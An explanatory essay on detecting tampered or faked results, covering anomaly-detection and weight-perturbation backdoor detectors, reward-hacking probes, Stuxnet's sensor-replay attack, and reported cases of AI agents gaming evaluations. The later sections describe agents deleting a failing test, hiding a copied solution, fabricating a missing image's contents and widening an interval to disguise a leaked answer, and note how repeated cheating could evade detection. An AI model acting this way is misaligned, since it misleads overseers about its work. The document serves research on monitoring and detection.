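With two classifiers, the method finds the unlabelled cases on which they already come closest to disagreeing and trains them to disagree more confidently on those cases. If there are 1,000 unlabelled cases and the assumed disagreement rate is at least 10 per cent, one version picks 100 of them. A few true labels can then show which classifier has learned the right concept.

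Daniels and colleagues report competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using any untrusted measurements. Because their method doesn't need the mixed measurements that the evidence probe depends on, it might suffer less if a tamperer stopped leaving half-finished fakes. But it needs an assumption about how often the concepts disagree. In their experiments on other datasets, a version that assumed a disagreement rate of at least 50 per cent did poorly when the true rate was lower. In the vault, this rate depends on how common tampering is, which cannot be inferred from the footage. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the rate from how the training loss behaves on held-out data.

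### Models with two ways of answering

In the "quirky" experiments by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, a language model learns to answer questions correctly when the prompt names Alice and to use a faulty rule when it names Bob. Bob's rule often gives the right answer too. On those questions, an overseer who sees only the answers can't tell which method the model used. The questions therefore allow a matched comparison between two methods that give the same answer, which many other experiments lack.

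In the original experiments, which Mallen and colleagues first released in 2023, one anomaly detector reached an AUROC of 0.94. But every normal prompt contained the name Alice and every quirky prompt contained the name Bob, so a detector could do well by responding to an unfamiliar name in the activations, without detecting any difference in how the model computed its answer.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* corrected this in 2025 by using 16 names for each character. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, and the test set contained hard questions with twelve other names for each character, so every test name was new to the detector, whichever way the model answered. In a comparison using one detector on Mistral 7B, a small open language model, the extra names made detection no easier, and often much harder, on every task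 except modular addition.

Many of the detectors use Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a case is from the trusted average while taking account of how activations normally vary together. For activations *h*, with trusted average μ and covariance matrix Σ, it is

√((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ)).

Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally far from the average in ordinary (Euclidean) distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 1.0 and 4.5. The second point is much more suspicious because the two activations normally rise and fall together.

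The most successful detector also used the unlabelled test data. It gave extra weight to directions in which the activations varied more in the test data than in the trusted data, because a second way of answering could cause the extra variation. Its average AUROC across tasks was 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. On questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, it scored 0.926 and 0.806.

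These last two figures are the best evidence here for the idea behind mechanistic anomaly detection. They hardly differ from the overall averages, so the detector did not depend on seeing a wrong answer. But the prompt still contains a name that indicates which rule to use, and the detector may respond to the model's representation of that character rather than to the calculation that follows.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for four of the tasks.

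| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring numbers | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Adding numbers | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Comparing city populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The populations task was a difficult test because the honest answer was always "true" on the easy questions and never "true" on the hard ones. The sentiment task did not have this problem, and switching the name strongly changed the models' answers on it, yet the average detector did no better than guessing.

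Some individual detectors did better on sentiment, with AUROCs up to 0.76 on Mistral, but the researchers could identify them only because they had the true labels. An overseer would have to choose a detector in advance. Running many at once would have limited benefit, because most detectors that used activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks. The AUROCs of two common types correlated at 0.97 across tasks and layers. The researchers concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks.

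### Small weight changes that reveal a shared mechanism

Keenan and colleagues test for unusual mechanisms by changing a model's weights instead of comparing activations. They make many small random changes and record how each one affects the loss on different inputs. For a new input, the loss measures how strongly the altered model still favours the original model's answer, so the test doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

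If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. Suppose a model recognises aeroplanes by their wings, but a hidden trigger in the corner of an image also makes it answer "aeroplane". Altering the wing detector affects all the ordinary aeroplane images, but may hardly affect an image with the trigger. The invented numbers below show how the loss might differ from its average across five weight changes.

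| Weight change | Trusted aeroplane | New honest aeroplane | Image with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | +3 | +1 |
| Second | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Fourth | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Fifth | −2 | −3 | +1 |

The honest image has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted one, and the image with the trigger has a correlation of 0. The simplest version of the detector averages these correlations over the whole trusted set and flags inputs with a low average. The language-model tests used 1,000 sets of altered weights.

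For small changes, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

*g*ᵀ(β*H* + γ*I*)⁻¹*g*′.

Here *g* and *g*′ are the gradients of the two losses, which give the effect of each weight, and *H* describes how sharply the loss on trusted data curves as the weights change. The constants β and γ keep the altered weights close to the original ones. A hidden mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mostly on weight changes that barely affect trusted cases, so the correlation between its gradient and the gradient on trusted cases should be low.

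In one test, a language model read a short biography followed by a request. It gave a fixed hostile reply if the biography described a software engineer and answered helpfully otherwise. Keenan and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance on the activations. The best of the other activation-based methods reached 0.761.

This is a large improvement, but the observations don't match, so anyone can separate the two groups perfectly by reading the replies. The different replies may also explain some of the detector's success, because the detector measures the loss on whatever the model wrote. Weight changes could affect the loss on a hostile sentence and a helpful answer differently even if no unusual mechanism determined which one the model wrote.

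In the image experiments, the label alone can separate most of the successful triggers from the honest images. These experiments look better matched because a triggered image gets the same label as an honest aeroplane, but the honest test images come from every class, while the successful triggers all lead to one label. With ten equally common classes, a detector that flagged every image labelled "aeroplane" would catch all the successful triggers and flag only about a tenth of the honest images, for an AUROC of about 0.95. It would be no use as a defence, because it would need to know the attacker's target and would reject every real aeroplane.

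A fair test would compare triggered images only with honest images that get the same label. Keenan and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They mapped images from one such model by the correlations between the images' losses, and honest and triggered images with the target label formed clearly separate groups.

They also trained a network with about 12,500 weights to recognise handwritten digits, and compared honest and triggered images that it classified as "zero". They ranked directions of weight change by how sharply each affects the loss on trusted images. The top 208 directions accounted for 90 per cent of the gradient on honest images, but triggered images needed 1,605 to reach the same share. In their theory, detection requires a certain ratio to exceed 1, and here it was 1.15. The network therefore processed the two kinds of image differently, though by this measure the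 margin was small.

The detector also tolerated some contamination of the trusted set. When 5 per cent of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. However, the detector took about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation-based methods. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster monitor first and using their test only on the inputs it flags. Models trained to disguise their activations can defeat tests that rely on activations.

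In both this work and the quirky experiments, the researchers planted the anomaly themselves and put its trigger, a name or a job, in the prompt, where a person who knew what to look for could find it. Tampering that a model learned by itself might have no such marker, and it might share far more of its internal mechanisms with honest work. For example, faking test results takes much of the same programming skill as passing the tests.

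### Probes for reward hacking

Recent studies examine models that learn during training to *reward hack*, that is, to earn a high score by exploiting how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that a monitor reading a model's activations can often detect reward hacking even when the visible output looks harmless or ambiguous. The monitor can also flag it while the model is still writing, whereas a judge model that reads finished answers can flag it only afterward.

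Looking harmless to a judge is a much weaker condition than having the same distribution as honest outputs, because a better judge might have noticed something. If the outputs did match honest ones in distribution, that would also limit the probe, because a language model with fixed weights has the same activations whenever it has read and written the same text.

A probe on such a model can therefore outperform a perfect reader only if the model has information that the reader lacks, such as private reasoning or the output of a tool.

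In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), researchers gave a model the same tasks and proposed solutions at each stage of its training. They used probes to track how the model represented whether a solution was correct, whether it would score well, and how someone might exploit the scoring. Because the text stayed the same, it cannot explain any change between stages in a probe's output for a given solution.

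This can show that training has changed how a model represents cheating, but it doesn't test whether a probe can separate a tampered result from an honest one that looks the same. The labels also came from the model's own answers to questions about each solution, so the probes learned to predict those answers, which might be wrong.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) looks for a warning sign that comes before reward hacking. Its researchers identified a pattern of activations for a task that is "going badly", which grew stronger as failed attempts accumulated. They identified it without using any examples of hacking, so it could not have picked up telltale features of hacked answers. They then strengthened or weakened the pattern to test whether it causes reward hacking, and concluded that it does.

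A signal like this could make an overseer suspect tampering before the observation arrives. The observation itself will be no help. But a struggling model may still finish the task honestly, and the planner in the vault could put up the screen on the first night without struggling.

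## Recorded tampering and how close it came to perfect

In most of those experiments, researchers planted the tampering and knew where to look, whereas outside the laboratory somebody has to notice it first. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, found two separate attacks in the code, and only the earlier one used a recording. The usual account, in which operators watched a recording of normal readings while their centrifuges broke, is therefore partly wrong.

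### A 21-second loop

Natanz ran thousands of centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades. The centrifuges broke often, so a protection system closed valves around failing machines and vented gas when the pressure rose. The first attack took over the industrial controllers that ran this system. It recorded the sensor inputs for 21 seconds, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves to trap gas in the cascade. The plant's control program kept running, but it received false inputs and its outputs had no effect. The control room screens and any software alarms received the same loop.

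The replay loop alone would not have been enough, because separate small controllers measured the pressure and decided when to open the exhaust valves. Langner thinks the malware changed their calibration so that they treated any pressure as normal. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012) point out in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* that a plain replay needs no knowledge of the plant, but this attack required a lot of it, down to the numbering of individual pressure sensors.

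Even so, the false record was far from perfect. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), a security company's analysis of the code, puts the attack phase at about seven minutes, long enough for the 21-second loop to play 20 times. Real pressure readings fluctuate. Even if a sensor were so steady that each reading had an independent 99 per cent chance of matching the one from 21 seconds earlier, the chance that all 399 readings after the first play would match is only about 2 per cent. If each had a 90 per cent chance, it is less than one in 10¹⁸. A short program that compared each sensor's readings with its own recent past could have caught the loop, but the people and alarms monitoring the system were only looking for abnormal pressure.

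### A frozen speed reading

The second attack, in 2009, was much simpler, and the speed readings it left may have exactly matched those of normal operation. It raised the rotors from their normal 63,000 revolutions per minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes. About a month later it took fifty minutes to slow them to 120 and bring them back up. During each attack the malware suspended the normal control program, which also updated the speed values in the controller's memory. Any screen that displayed those values would have kept showing the ones from before the attack, and they would have looked normal because centrifuge speed is constant in normal operation. Langner is not sure that Natanz displayed the speed at all.

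Other evidence did not match. Staff could have heard 164 centrifuges slow almost to a stop and speed up again, if they had taken off their ear protection. Engineers running diagnostics could have noticed that the normal program had stopped for up to an hour. According to Symantec, the malware intercepted requests to read the controller's code and hid the changes it had made. But the attackers left the protection system working, so it would have continued to isolate broken centrifuges and show them on its screen.

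False readings could not remove the physical evidence of broken centrifuges, but that evidence did not show what had broken them. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010. Yet officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put normal breakage at up to 10 per cent a year, or about 180 machines in 11 cascades. Langner notes that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause, and that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

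Stuxnet's behaviour on ordinary Windows computers exposed it. The later version spread by itself, using unpatched Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which made it conspicuous. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, reported it in June 2010 because of the way it spread through shortcut files. In August, Symantec reported that it could also alter industrial controllers.

The version with the loop was much harder to find. Someone uploaded a sample to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it at the time. The later version still contained the old attack code, switched off, and Symantec eventually identified an older version after finding clues in the newer one. Langner thinks the earlier attack might never have been discovered without the later, less carefully hidden one.

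### AI agents that fake their results

When an AI agent writes software, the observation is usually a score, a set of test results or the agent's final report. The action sequence corresponds to the transcript, which contains the commands the agent ran and sometimes its written reasoning. People can often read the transcript, unlike the vault's commands.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a collection of such transcripts in 2025 called MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts). It has 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. In 103 of them, a model tried to bypass or ignore its task's constraints without being prompted to. METR found these cases by investigating anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having AI models classify transcripts. People then reviewed every one.

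Searching for anomalous scores can reveal a flaw in the observation itself, while the other searches rely on the transcript. In one task, an agent had to speed up a script that trains a model. It skipped the training and linked to the existing reference model. A score based on speed could look suspicious if the script finished faster than any real training could. If the agent had added a delay to make the time plausible, the score would have looked ordinary, but the link would still have been in the transcript.

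AI monitors that read the transcripts did well on the reviewed cases, with an AUROC of up to 0.96 for reward hacking. Access to the models' written reasoning made little difference, probably because the cheating was visible in their code. Reasoning was much more useful for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR looked for unprompted sandbagging and found none, but it thinks some forms cannot be detected from a transcript.

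In a more recent evaluation, METR (2026) detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than for any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure. Someone who saw only which tasks the model had "passed" could have overestimated this length more than twentyfold.

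### What the activations showed

In several 2026 cases, investigators at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also examined internal activations. One of their tools is a model trained to write short descriptions of activations. Anthropic warns that these descriptions can include invented details, so a single description is weak evidence.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a developer's report on the model's testing and risks, describes a model told to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. The model's fix broke another test, so the model deleted that test's file, arguing that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported truthfully that all five tests passed, but did not mention the deletion.

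The model never mentioned grading in writing, but descriptions of its activations referred to a grader on about a tenth of the tokens (the fragments of text the model processes) and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A separate method found signs that the model represented its action as breaking a rule, but none of a grader. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts of a grader affected the model's actions. Anyone reading the commands could see the deletion, so the activations added evidence about what the model represented while deleting the tests.

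Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports another case, in which activations played a larger part. A coding agent found the finished solution to its task in the project's version history and used it, which the task did not forbid. Its final report presented a clean result without mentioning the source. A probe for boredom flagged the transcript. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the solution but justified its choice as ordinary engineering, while the decoded activations described reasoning that had to "appear" to be good engineering.

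The same system card includes a case in which the model wrote no reasoning. A user asked about an image, but a placeholder with no picture had replaced the file. The model described the missing image in detail and showed no confusion, while its decoded activations contained repeated references to fabrication. Someone who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt it, but opening the file would have shown that the picture was missing.

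An early version of Mythos Preview made the most deliberate recorded attempt to imitate an honest result. The model had been told not to read certain database records, but its overly broad search returned the answer. It submitted the leaked number and widened the confidence interval around it so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight", and it stated this reasoning in its written text. Its activations showed no concerning features when it wrote the search, which suggests that the leak was accidental.

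The wider interval hid only one sign of cheating. If honest estimates have Gaussian errors and accurate 95 per cent intervals, about 8 per cent of them will fall within one-twentieth of the interval's half-width from the truth. A grader who knew the true answer therefore could not conclude much from one estimate that close. But three honest estimates in a row would all be that close only about once in 2,000 times, so a model that cheated repeatedly would also have to add errors to its answers to avoid detection.

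These cases differ in where the evidence was.

| Case | Could the observation expose it? | What did expose it, or could have |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet's pressure loop | Yes, if someone checked for repetition | Code left in a later version |
| Stuxnet's frozen speed | Not the speed reading | The worm's behaviour on Windows |
| MALT runs with anomalous scores | Yes | The score, then a review of the transcript |
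| MALT runs found by keyword | Not necessarily | The transcript |
| Deleted test | Not the final report | The agent's commands |
| Copied solution | Not the final report | A probe, then the written reasoning |
| Missing image | Not the answer | The input file and the activations |
| Leaked answer | Hardly, from one submission | The written reasoning |

### The cases nobody finds

Every case in the table left a trace that somebody found. A list of known cases therefore shows how tampering is discovered, but not how often it stays hidden. If investigators know of 100 cases in 10,000 runs, tampering may have occurred in 1 per cent of runs and been caught every time, or in 20 per cent and been caught one time in twenty. METR says the labels in MALT do not give a meaningful base rate, partly because METR looked hardest at tasks likely to produce anomalous scores.

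The observations cannot narrow this range at all for perfect tampering, just as the vault's footage could not. Searching them turns up nothing whether none of the good-looking records are perfect fakes or all of them are.

Comparing two searches can help estimate how many ordinary cases of tampering investigators missed. Suppose a search of scores finds 60 cases, a search of keywords finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The keyword search found half of the cases that the score search found. If the searches are independent and every case is equally easy to find, the keyword search also found about half of all cases, so there are about 100 in total. The two searches together found 80, so they missed about 20. But neither search can find a model that tampers, writes nothing suspicious and produces a normal score, so the estimate leaves such cases out.

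MALT includes 1,505 runs in which METR prompted models to underperform or misbehave in similar ways and told them not to reveal it in their code or outputs. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the best monitors caught 80 to 90 per cent of the bad runs in the reviewed data. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that models might manage something subtler, so the detection rate for careful tampering could be much lower.

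METR nevertheless sees the detection and reporting of GPT-5.6 Sol's overt cheating as a positive sign about some of OpenAI's safety practices, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. This is reasonable evidence that OpenAI looks for overt cheating and reports what it finds, but much weaker evidence about cheating that a model conceals. Apollo Research, which also tested the model, found that it wrote about being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did, either because it recognised tests less often or because it mentioned them less.

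Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that monitoring found no sandbagging and no long-running strategic deception. But Mythos 5.1 was also among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks without detection, which the company takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This presents the same difficulty as before, because monitoring is less likely to catch a model that hides such behaviour well, so finding none is weaker evidence that it doesn't occur.

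Random inspections avoid this problem if they do not rely on the suspect record. If someone opens 300 vaults chosen at random and finds the real diamond in every one, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of vaults are missing their diamond. The quality of the camera footage does not affect this result, provided that nobody can fake the inspection too.
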